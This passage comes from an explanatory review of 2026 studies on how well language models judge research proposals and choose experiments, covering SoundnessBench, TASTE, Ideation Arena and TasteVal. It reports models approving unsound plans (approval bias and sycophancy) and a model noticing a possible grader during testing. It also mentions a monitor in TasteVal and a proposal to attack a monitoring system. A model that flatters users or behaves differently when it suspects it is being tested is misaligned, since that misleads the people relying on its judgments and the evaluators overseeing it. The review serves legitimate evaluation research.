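Zheng and colleagues used their predictor to choose experiments in ForeAgent, a research agent that writes ten candidate programs at each improvement step, has DeepSeek compare them, and runs only the favourite. A comparison counts only if DeepSeek states a confidence of at least 0.7. On five scientific competitions, with three runs each, ForeAgent reached its peak performance in about a sixth of the time that an otherwise similar agent needed. Its final programs also beat about 6% more of the human contestants than the other agent's did. However, five competitions is a small sample, and three of them had also supplied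 pairs for the offline test.

A judge that is right only 61.5% of the time can still help a lot. As a rough calculation, if the candidates' scores follow a bell curve and the judge's ranking has a correlation of 0.22 with the truth, its top choice out of ten will on average be about a third of a standard deviation better than a random pick. A perfect judge's choice would be about one and a half standard deviations better. The agent gets the smaller gain at every step and builds on the results, and a bad pick wastes only one run.

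Foster, Al Omari and colleagues ran a larger test in August 2026 (*AI Research Preference Models*). Their agent works on a machine-learning task by building a tree of programs. Originally, it took the best program so far, wrote a modified version, ran it and added the result to the tree. In the new version, the agent writes 15 modified programs, a language model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The model also sees earlier programs from the tree with their scores. The researchers had it rank candidates because language models had proved unreliable at predicting scores, a skill that TasteVal tests directly.

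The test used 20 tasks, with ten 24-hour runs on each. A score of 0 is the worst result by any agent, and 1 is the best published result. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the programs and judged them, so a stronger model's advice can't explain the improvement.

| How the agent chose what to run | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| A model compared the candidates' plans and code | 0.711 | 14.9 |
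| A model compared them after short pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| All candidates run, best validation score kept | 0.748 | not reported |

The last row is a ceiling that no real agent could reach within the budget, because the researchers ran all 15 candidates at each step but counted only one against the budget. Relative to that ceiling, reading the plans and code achieved about 42% of the possible improvement, and the pilot experiments raised this to about 70%. Both methods reached the unguided agent's final score in less than two thirds of the time. The hours in the table include the pilot experiments but not the time the model spent comparing candidates. For the judge that only read, the comparisons took 0.66 hours per run, and including that time lowers its final score slightly, to 0.708.

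The advantage was not consistent, however. On a randomly chosen task, a random guided run beats a random unguided one about 59% of the time with either method. The lower ends of the 95% intervals are 50.7% and 50.2%, just above an even chance. The researchers tested only one agent design with one model, so the size of the saving could be quite different with other designs or models.

Before the live runs, the team tested its judges on 1,000 pairs from earlier searches on other tasks. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 64.7% and 67.4% by reading alone. Another model that read all three of their arguments before deciding scored 69.4%. A GPT-5 judge that could spend five minutes on pilot experiments scored 78.5%, and with four hours it scored 84.0%. The pilots were simplified versions of the candidates, with changes such as less data or shorter training. Running pilots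 therefore improved accuracy more than adding opinions did, and most of the improvement came in the first few minutes. Some simplifications made the judge less accurate, such as leaving out the schedule that changes the learning rate during training, because some candidates depended on it.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines another source of evidence, the results of earlier experiments. A world model predicts what will happen if someone takes a given action, in this case changing a research set-up. The team used 2,653 experiments from nine set-ups, covering the initial training of language models, their later training and how fast they run. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors, an average of about 65 per experiment, so avoiding even a few bad ones would be worthwhile.

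The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a description of each proposed change and asked how much it would improve the result. The correlation between the model's ranking of the changes and the true ranking averaged 0.51 across five set-ups without records of earlier experiments, and 0.77 with records from the same set-up. In a separate test on five projects that train language models, records from other set-ups raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. When the model had to choose three experiments out of 16, records from the same set-up cut the loss from missing the best one by 58%, and records from other set-ups cut it by 52%. In one of the five projects, records from other set-ups did not improve the choice.

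Records from another project need careful reading. For example, switching to versions of the Muon optimizer had improved results in most earlier projects, so a simple statistical method based on the most similar past experiments predicted that a Muon variant would help in a project called Nanochat. The variant made the result worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly from the project's description, without any records.

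The team also had the model choose experiments over several rounds, with a limit of 24 in total. Compared with the same model starting without records, starting with records from the same set-up made the best improvement it found 15.8% larger, and starting with records from other set-ups made it 11.6% larger. Because the model chose the experiments in every case, the comparison measures only the value of the records. It also leaves out the work of producing them, though this doesn't matter for a laboratory that already has years of results on file.

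Results differ on whether a model predicts better when it reasons for longer. Ren and colleagues found no consistent gain. Wang and colleagues found a small gain in one of their set-ups, where raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Adding records while keeping the effort low raised it to 0.89. Foster and colleagues found that their judge improved steadily with more reasoning, perhaps because it had earlier programs and scores to reason about.

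### When the higher score is not the better direction

All of these tests treat the higher-scoring idea as the right answer, and several leave out the pairs where that answer would be least certain. Foster and colleagues dropped near-ties from their offline test, Zheng and colleagues removed ambiguous pairs, Ren and colleagues required a clear winner, and Mule and colleagues kept only pairs at least 0.8 standard deviations apart. These exclusions are reasonable ways to avoid grading a model on noise, but real candidates are often close in quality, so accuracy in daily use would probably be lower. The harm would be limited, since a researcher loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two similar ideas.

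Running an experiment does not always identify the better idea either. Agents usually check their programs on data set aside for that purpose, and the programs are later scored on hidden test data. Zheng and colleagues found that the program that did better on the check also did better on the hidden data only 72.2% of the time. The 61.5% that their model achieved in seconds should be compared with this 72.2%, which can take hours of computing to obtain.

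A benchmark score also omits much of what makes a direction worth following. A method can win because its inventors tuned it more carefully, or win by a point while using ten times as much compute. A method that loses at first can still lead to a better line of work. *Proof of Time* therefore also tests whether models can predict later signals, including citations, awards and changes in what researchers work on. These signals can reflect importance that a leaderboard misses, but they also reflect what is fashionable.

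Foster and colleagues tried to account for later promise in an offline test on their own searches. They counted one program as better than another if it or any of its descendants reached a higher score than the other program and its descendants did, even if it scored worse at first. This definition is closer to what a researcher means by a promising direction. But the original agent had always built on whichever program was ahead, so programs with good early scores got more descendants and more chances to produce a high score. If the agent abandoned a program that scored poorly at first, the test counts that program as the worse choice, even if a few more steps would have put it ahead.

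## Rejecting a weak proposal

A researcher with only one plan needs to know whether to go ahead with it at all. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve language models one machine-learning plan at a time and asked whether its method was sound, meaning that the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. Under this definition, a plan can be sound even if the idea is dull or turns out to be wrong.

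### Sound and unsound plans from real papers

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. They kept papers on which confident reviewers largely agreed, then labelled a paper sound if its soundness score averaged at least 3 and unsound if it averaged 2 or less, dropping those in between. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results. Other models checked the extracts against the papers, and the team discarded any extract with less than 70% of its claims supported. This left 1,099 plans, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

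One of the unsound plans was to use the absolute value as a neural network's activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. The hypothesis was that it would suit image generation, among other things. But every experiment used MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, and the generated images were checked only by eye. Reviewers gave the paper an average soundness score of 1.0.

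The reviewers had read whole papers, so they may have marked some down for disappointing results that nobody could have foreseen from the plan. To check this, the team had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans, one researcher per plan, from the same information the models received. Judging from the published scores, these researchers called about 241 of the plans unsound, while the reviewers' labels counted 208 as unsound, and the two sets of labels agreed on about 80% of plans. The researchers rejected about 92% of the plans the reviewers' labels counted as unsound, so most of the problems were visible in advance, but they also rejected about 42% of the plans labelled sound.

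### Approving the unsound plans

The models made the opposite mistake and approved most of the unsound plans, 74.0% on average, along with 91.8% of the sound ones. This is a clear case of approval bias, which Ho and colleagues call an optimism bias. Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B approved 98% of the unsound plans. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the strictest and rejected 64.6% of them, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. The reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain the bias. Among the 327 plans that the researchers judged, the models approved 64.8% of those the researchers labeled unsound and 65.3% of those the reviewers labeled unsound.

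Accuracy can hide this bias when unsound plans are rare. The table below applies the measured rates to an imaginary set of 1,000 plans, 100 of which are unsound. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on the real set, where 42% of the plans are unsound.

| Judge | Unsound plans rejected (of 100) | Sound plans rejected (of 900) | Accuracy on these 1,000 | Accuracy on the real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
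| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 58.3% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 2 | 5 | 89.7% | 58.8% |
| Average of the twelve models | 26 | 74 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 229 | 73.6% | 70.4% |

The judge that approves everything has the highest accuracy on the 1,000 plans but catches none of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4 catches the most unsound plans but has the lowest accuracy, because it also rejects sound plans, which outnumber unsound ones nine to one. The average model approves 900 of the 1,000 plans, including 74 unsound ones, so its approval lowers the chance that a plan is unsound only from 10% to about 8%.

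Subtracting the share of unsound plans a judge approves from the share of sound plans it approves gives a score that doesn't depend on the mix of sound and unsound plans. Guessing scores zero and perfect judgement scores 100 points. The average model scores about 18 points, and a rule that Ho and colleagues based only on the length of the plan scores about 22, although they used the labels to set its cut-off. On the 327 plans, the human researchers score about 50 points against the reviewers' labels, and the best model scores about 38. Each plan had only one human judge, so the human figure is a rough guide to what experts can do.

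Models sometimes identify a flaw in a plan and still approve the plan. One unsound plan was to save computing by training a speech system on both audio and video but running it on only one of them. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan had no measure of how much computing the system used and too few tests of the new component, but still called it sound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the missing measurements might be implicit. Ho and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to familiar benchmarks and baselines, and may treat "sound" as meaning only that a plan has no fatal flaw. If so, a researcher may learn more from a model's objections than from its verdict.

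Obvious faults do change a model's verdict. When the team replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound plans with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The faults that models miss are subtler and more like the mistakes researchers make.

### Stricter prompts and stronger models

The simplest fix is to ask the model to be stricter. In a second test, Ho and colleagues told the models to call a plan unsound unless it gave clear evidence of rigour. The average model then approved 19.9% of the unsound plans, but its approval of sound plans fell from 91.8% to 36.2%. The gap between the two approval rates narrowed from 18 points to 16, so the prompt made the models harsher without making them better at telling good plans from bad.

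The averages hide large differences between models. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every plan, so its verdicts were useless for telling sound plans from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 72.2% of the unsound plans and still approved 66.4% of the sound ones. The gap between its rejection rates for unsound and sound plans grew from 25 points to 39 with the strict prompt. A laboratory could therefore benefit from a strict prompt, but it would need to test its own model on plans of known quality.

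The evidence on model size is also mixed. The 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 approved 69.0% of unsound plans, while the 35-billion-parameter version approved 80.8%. Ho and colleagues rightly conclude that size does not correct the bias. However, approval of sound plans rose even more, from 71.8% to 92.8%, so the larger model was better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

Newer models rejected more of the unsound plans. The share rejected rose from 13.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 5.5% for GPT-4o to 64.6% for GPT-5.4. Developers have released stronger models since this test, so 74% may overstate the current rate of false approvals.

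Looking up related work did not solve the problem either. The team tried ScholarEval, a system that searches the literature before scoring a plan out of 10. With a pass mark of 7, it approved nearly every plan. With a pass mark of 8, it still approved about two thirds of the unsound plans and rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

### Sycophancy

Ho and colleagues tested whether approval bias comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, for example by favouring an answer that matches the user's stated beliefs over a true one. The training that turns a language model into an assistant may also make it agreeable, so they compared a Qwen3.5 model before and after that training. The model rejected 19.0% of the unsound plans before the training and 19.2% after, so the bias was already there. Other model families could be different.

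The test's standard prompt also didn't suggest which verdict the user wanted, so the models had no user opinion to agree with. Approval bias and sycophancy are therefore separate problems, and an assistant could have both. A researcher who asks about a plan usually wrote it and hopes it is good, which may make approval more likely than in this test.

*SoundnessBench* does not measure how much more likely, but its results with the strict prompt show that wording alone can reverse a model's verdict on the same plan. The *SciΠvot* results also suggest that models are easily influenced during real projects, since they did worse when they could read the agent's project files. A sensible precaution is to present a plan neutrally, without saying whose it is or what answer would be welcome.

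### Agreeing with researchers about safety proposals

A research proposal can be sound and still not be worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which AI safety proposals are better.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that people had written for the programme. Claude Opus 4.6 read these and suggested questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some questions of its own. For each of 45 questions, the model wrote 80 new proposals. The team used automated graders to help narrow each set to three, leaving 135 in total. One proposal was to test whether a model can attack a monitoring system more successfully after operating inside it than after only reading its specification.

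Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence, but stayed close to chance for less confident judgements. In 17% of the original disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

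For the final test, the team kept pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. It also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. A single researcher supplied about 40% of the labels.

To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. The labels and scores agreed 77% of the time, although other choices about which pairs to drop would have given figures between 70% and 82%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

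The models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### The uncertainty in 92 pairs

With 92 pairs, the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 69% for a score of 60%, and 32% to 51% for a score of 41%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same proposals appear in several pairs. The team also tested 19 models, and if each had guessed independently at random, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5's overall score is therefore weak evidence that it can judge these proposals at all.

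Fable 5 did better on part of the test. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, with an interval of roughly 58% to 78%. This implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions had told both researchers and models not to judge on that basis. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. In ordinary use, answering the question well is a legitimate reason to prefer a proposal, so part of this failure may be specific to the test.

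More reasoning also helped Fable 5, raising its result from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. The increase was from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal on its own, which is closer to what a researcher with one plan would ask. But the team used the scores Fable 5 gave only to see which proposal in a pair scored higher, and did not test whether a low score was a reliable warning.

The results show that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals with a colleague, but not that they do worse than a researcher reading alone. The 77% figure comes from researchers who had had such a discussion, which the models could not do. Before discussion, researchers' strongly confident preferences with the same two-point gap matched other researchers' preferences 59% of the time when the proposals answered different questions. Fable 5 reached 69% on such pairs, though the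 two figures come from different sets of pairs.

### Automated judges and individual votes

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, collected far more votes. They gave 24 systems the titles and abstracts of a published paper's references and had each system propose a new method. Then 105 computer-science researchers compared the proposals in pairs, without knowing which systems had written them, and cast more than 6,000 votes. To judge overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather spend time and resources on, which is close to a real decision.

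Fourteen models then judged the same pairs. They matched the researchers' votes on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview scoring highest. Guessing would score about 51%, because ties earn half credit.

These scores are higher than those in *TASTE*, probably in part because the proposals were easier to tell apart. A single system wrote and filtered all the *TASTE* proposals, while those in *Ideation Arena* ranged from detailed plans with equations to short outlines full of generic terms. A judge can score fairly well on such a mix by preferring detail. When two systems were about equally strong, the researchers preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time and the automated judges 58.9%.

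The researchers often disagreed with one another too. Two who voted on the same pair of proposals agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. If every vote had to favor one proposal, even a judge who always gave the majority view would match an individual researcher at most about 68% of the time. Gemini's 72.6% is above that limit, so it and the 56.8% figure were probably calculated with different rules for ties or from different pairs. Still, much of the gap between the judges' scores and 100% reflects disagreement among the researchers rather than model errors.

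The judges did worst on feasibility, which here means whether a proposal is realistic given the available data and hardware. Only three of the fourteen matched the researchers more than 60% of the time. A weakness here would matter a lot in an assistant meant to stop people from starting impractical projects. But the researchers also agreed with each other least on feasibility, so their votes are a less reliable standard.

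The researchers could also vote that both proposals were bad, but they rarely did, even for the lowest-ranked systems. Chen and colleagues did not give the automated judges this option, so the test cannot show whether a model would reject two weak proposals.

### When the experts are wrong

All these scores treat a model's disagreement with experts as an error. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested the experts' own judgement by having people carry out the ideas. In an earlier study, reviewers who did not know the source of each idea had rated ideas from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human experts. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from one of the two groups and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 researchers reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing the source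 of the ideas. Wen and colleagues later used these projects for their small test on unpublished ideas.

The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

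The model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures beforehand, and lower on all four afterwards. With only 43 projects, the later human lead could be due to chance. But scores for the model's ideas fell by significantly more on every measure, so the study gives good evidence that they lost their advantage, but not that they were worse.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they had only the proposal, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw the experiments, they noticed poor results, missing comparisons and high computing requirements. The people carrying out the ideas had also changed some details, such as replacing a costly evaluation by human raters with an automatic one in six of the model's ideas. But Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they left those six out.

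Disagreeing with experts about a proposal is not always a mistake. A model that had scored the agent's ideas lower than the first reviewers did would have come closer to the final scores. Across the projects, scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. Among the agent's ideas, the ones rated more exciting before execution even tended to be the ones rated less exciting afterwards.

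This is especially a concern for *TASTE* because a language model wrote all of its proposals. The researchers' 77% agreement may partly reflect which proposals sound appealing, and the appeal of proposals faded in the study by Si and colleagues. That study used an older model and covered only prompting methods for language models, so the effect may be smaller for safety proposals. The *TASTE* researchers also had instructions to judge the concepts and not just pick out text that sounded machine-written.

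Expert mistakes do not show that the models were right. Some of their disagreement in *TASTE* has causes unrelated to insight. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and the models most affected by order tended to score lower. Experts also seem better at judging soundness than promise. The researchers in *SoundnessBench* caught most of the unsound plans without seeing any results, but they only had to judge whether the experiments could test the hypothesis, which is a narrower question than whether the idea would succeed.

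When models and researchers disagree about a proposal, someone would have to carry it out to find out which is right. This takes a lot of time when people do the work. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours.

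## Spending a fixed experimental budget: TasteVal

Testing a research decision takes far less human time when a coding agent carries out the experiments. In TasteVal, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn used this approach to test a series of decisions. They gave a model a machine-learning problem and a fixed amount of computing. The model chose an experiment, received the result and chose another, until the computing ran out.

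### How a run works

TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep private so that models cannot learn them in training. They published an example task, choosing the training text for a small language model. The available text is about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, and the training uses only 500 million. The score is the trained model's average error on clean text, with every language counting equally. Since the pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, one decision is how often to repeat the Zulu documents. Another is how strictly to filter out spam, menus and cookie notices.

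The model under test plays the Researcher. It describes each experiment in words but may not write code. A second model, the Coder, runs the experiment and reports the numbers, without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score should come from the choice of experiments, not programming skill. A monitoring model sends back any description that leaves research decisions to the Coder. While an experiment runs, the Researcher can watch the training curves, ask another model how the work is going, or cancel the experiment.

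A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics processor or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees each submission's validation score, but its final result is the score of one chosen submission on hidden test data.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who directed the same Coder under the same limits. The experts had worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft Research, according to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026). The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, so a model has to beat the best of about three people, which is harder than beating a typical expert.

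### Turning scores into a compute multiplier

The main result is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

When the model finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If a model takes 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 4, its multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1. When the model finishes above the expert, only the time the model took to reach the expert's best score counts.

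Such comparisons become unreliable when the two sides are far apart in ability. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5, whichever is closest to it in release date. For the newest models, they measure the speed-up over Opus 5 and multiply it by an estimate of how much faster Opus 5 is than the experts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, is thus partly an estimate, because it was not compared directly with the experts.

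The table shows some of the results, with 95% intervals. Jaffe and Sherburn scaled the final scores so that a naive solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
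| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5's lead over people is less certain than its interval suggests, because the intervals treat the experts' results as fixed. Those results varied a great deal, and with only about three experts per task, a different group could have made the baseline much easier or harder to beat.

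The 2.3 multiplier also applies only to these tasks and, as Exame points out, does not mean that Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times better than a human at research in general. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

The division of labour could have hurt the models' performance, since the Researcher never sees the code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, a Claude Coder might understand a Claude Researcher's descriptions more easily than those written by people or by another company's model, and this check could not detect that advantage.

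### Faster progress in efficiency than in final scores

The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final scores have instead doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually slows as a run goes on. Suppose the expert's score is 0.85 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that needs all 40 hours to reach 0.85 has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. A later model that reaches 0.95 in 40 hours has a multiplier of 20/40 = 0.5, which is double the first model's, but its final score is only 12% higher. A third model reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, for a multiplier of 40/20 = 2, and finishes at 1.05. From the first model to the third, the multiplier rises eightfold and the final score rises by less than a quarter.

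The real results are similar. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score rose about 63%, from 0.70 to 1.14.

The faster trend is fairly robust. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated it in many ways, including comparing every model directly with the experts and leaving out the two newest models, and the typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The evidence that final scores did not accelerate is weaker. They found no statistically significant change in the final-score trend (p = 0.12), but the most likely point for a change was again the release of GPT-5.2, so final scores may have accelerated too little to detect with eight tasks.

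Which trend matters more depends on what a laboratory lacks. If it is short of computing power, a Researcher that reaches the same result in half the time is very useful. If it has plenty of computing power but has run out of good ideas, the final scores are a better guide, and on those the best model is only 14% ahead of the experts.

### Abandoning an experiment midway

A researcher who sees an experiment going badly can stop it and spend the remaining hours on something else. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 rarely did this, and usually cancelled an experiment only because of a bug. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the human experts typically changed one thing per experiment.

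The number of cancelled experiments suggests that other models were also slower than the experts to stop. The figures below are averages per run, and the human row covers only the best attempt at each task.

| Researcher | Experiments proposed | Cancelled | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert on each task | 48.8 | 5.4 | 11% |
| Opus 5.5 | 23.6 | 1.6 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 22.4 | 1.3 | 6% |
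| Fable 5.1 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 | 0.1 | 1% |

Bundling affects how soon a Researcher can respond to a bad result. If the 40 hours were spread evenly over the experiments that passed the monitor, each human experiment would take a little under an hour and each of Fable's about 1.7 hours. Suppose a Researcher wants to try four versions of an idea, each taking an hour, and the first result makes the whole idea look hopeless. A Researcher who proposed the versions one at a time can drop the other three and save three hours, but one who bundled them can save that time only by watching the curves and cancelling the run.

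The models also checked on work in progress less often, which gave them fewer chances to notice that an experiment was failing. Every human expert asked the progress-reporting model questions, with a median of 28 per run. Only 69% of model runs included any questions, and the median among those runs was 4.

The cancellation counts are not a good measure of judgement, though, because they include experiments stopped because of bugs, and nobody checked whether the cancelled experiments would have turned out well. Bundling can also be sensible, because versions tested together under the same conditions are easier to compare. GPT-6 Astra hardly ever cancelled anything, yet its estimated multiplier was above the experts'. A Researcher that lets a bad experiment finish and then drops the idea has still recognised a weak approach, but later and after using more of the budget.

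An unnecessary experiment in TasteVal wastes only an hour or two. The same habit would waste much more time in a project where one training run takes weeks, and an assistant there would need to recommend stopping before the result is in.

Some older models, such as o1, had a more basic problem. They often found one working solution and then spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. Newer models keep finding improvements for longer. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved the test score of their selected submission, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Late improvement isn't always a sign of skill, because a run that starts badly has more room to improve, but Fable 5.1's final scores were also much higher.

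### Telling an improvement from luck

Researchers also have to decide whether a better score means a better method. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the network's starting values, and a number called a seed controls these choices. The same method can score slightly higher or lower with a different seed, so a small improvement may be luck.

In the strongest human attempts, the experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude from the transcripts they reviewed that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant.

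This can mislead a Researcher in both directions. Suppose it tries 20 changes that have no effect and runs each one once. On average, the best of the 20 will score almost two standard deviations above the true value, so it will look like a clear success, and the Researcher may build its next experiments on it. A good idea may also look like a failure after one unlucky run, and the Researcher will not find out unless it repeats the run.

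One likely reason a model with this weakness could match or beat the experts is that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have little scoring noise, so single runs were more informative than they often are in research. A Researcher that skips repeat runs also has more of its budget left to try other ideas. The strongest models usually chose a final submission whose test score was close to the best of the run. Their poor habits with single runs evidently did little harm here, but they could do a lot of harm on a problem where results vary more.

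When Opus 4.8 also did the coding, it carried out about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to keep changes that had improved the validation score by luck. Waiting for a written report on each experiment may therefore make the Researcher a little more careful.

Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary research. Fable 5.1 mentioned a possible grader in about half of the 16 runs reviewed, and it usually chose the stricter reading of an unclear rule. In one run, it reasoned that the risk of losing its whole score outweighed a modest gain. A similar review of 16 GPT-6 Astra runs found no sign that the model knew it was being tested.

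### Thinking longer and writing down when to stop

A researcher has hours to think while an experiment runs, but models often just wait. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5 that had to keep working during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

This changed how it planned. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing an experiment's result, and it listed the conditions under which it would stop the experiment early. It also searched the literature much more widely. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.3 for ordinary Opus 5. Those cancellations made up 15% of the experiments it proposed, a higher share than the experts cancelled.

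Written stopping conditions are close to what a researcher would want from an assistant that flags weak lines of inquiry. For example, before a four-hour run, the assistant might say that the run is not worth finishing unless the error falls by 5% in the first hour. The researcher can then check that condition instead of relying on a general opinion. Setting the condition in advance also makes a disappointing result harder to explain away.

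On the six tasks used for the comparison, the longer-thinking version was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary Opus 5, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may have been no better. It also cost 53% more. Even if the gain is real, it could have come from the wider reading, the predictions or the extra thinking rather than the stopping conditions. To find out, an experimenter would need to give two Researchers the same amount of thinking and have only one write stopping conditions.

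The evidence that reasoning helps in general is better. Opus 5's multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. At medium effort the model roughly matched the experts, though the interval of 0.58 to 1.81 is wide.

### No inventions, from models or experts

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined whether the models had new ideas. They had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four groups:

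- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
- Composed submissions combine published components in a new way.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one published component.
- Invented submissions contain at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented. The best submission in a run might be a safe choice, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had about 1,600 experiments labelled, including failed and rejected ones. These came from the most efficient tenth of runs, and none of them counted as invented either.

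The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none were invented. The result is therefore not evidence that models are less inventive than the experts. It may reflect the tasks more than inventiveness, since someone with 40 hours of computing and a known scoring rule has good reason to use methods that already work. A labeller who can search the whole web can also find a precedent for most ideas.

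Most runs with multipliers below 0.5 ended in tuned submissions, while most runs at every higher level ended in composed ones. Models older than GPT-5.6 Sol rarely produced modified submissions, with at most one in 30. More efficient runs therefore tend to do more than adjust settings, although this does not prove that combining methods made them efficient. A researcher whose approach has failed may need only a good combination of known methods.

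Jaffe and Sherburn attribute progress so far mainly to tuning and to moderately difficult adaptation of existing methods, and they think it could slow if further gains require new ideas.

### Hiding the scoring rule

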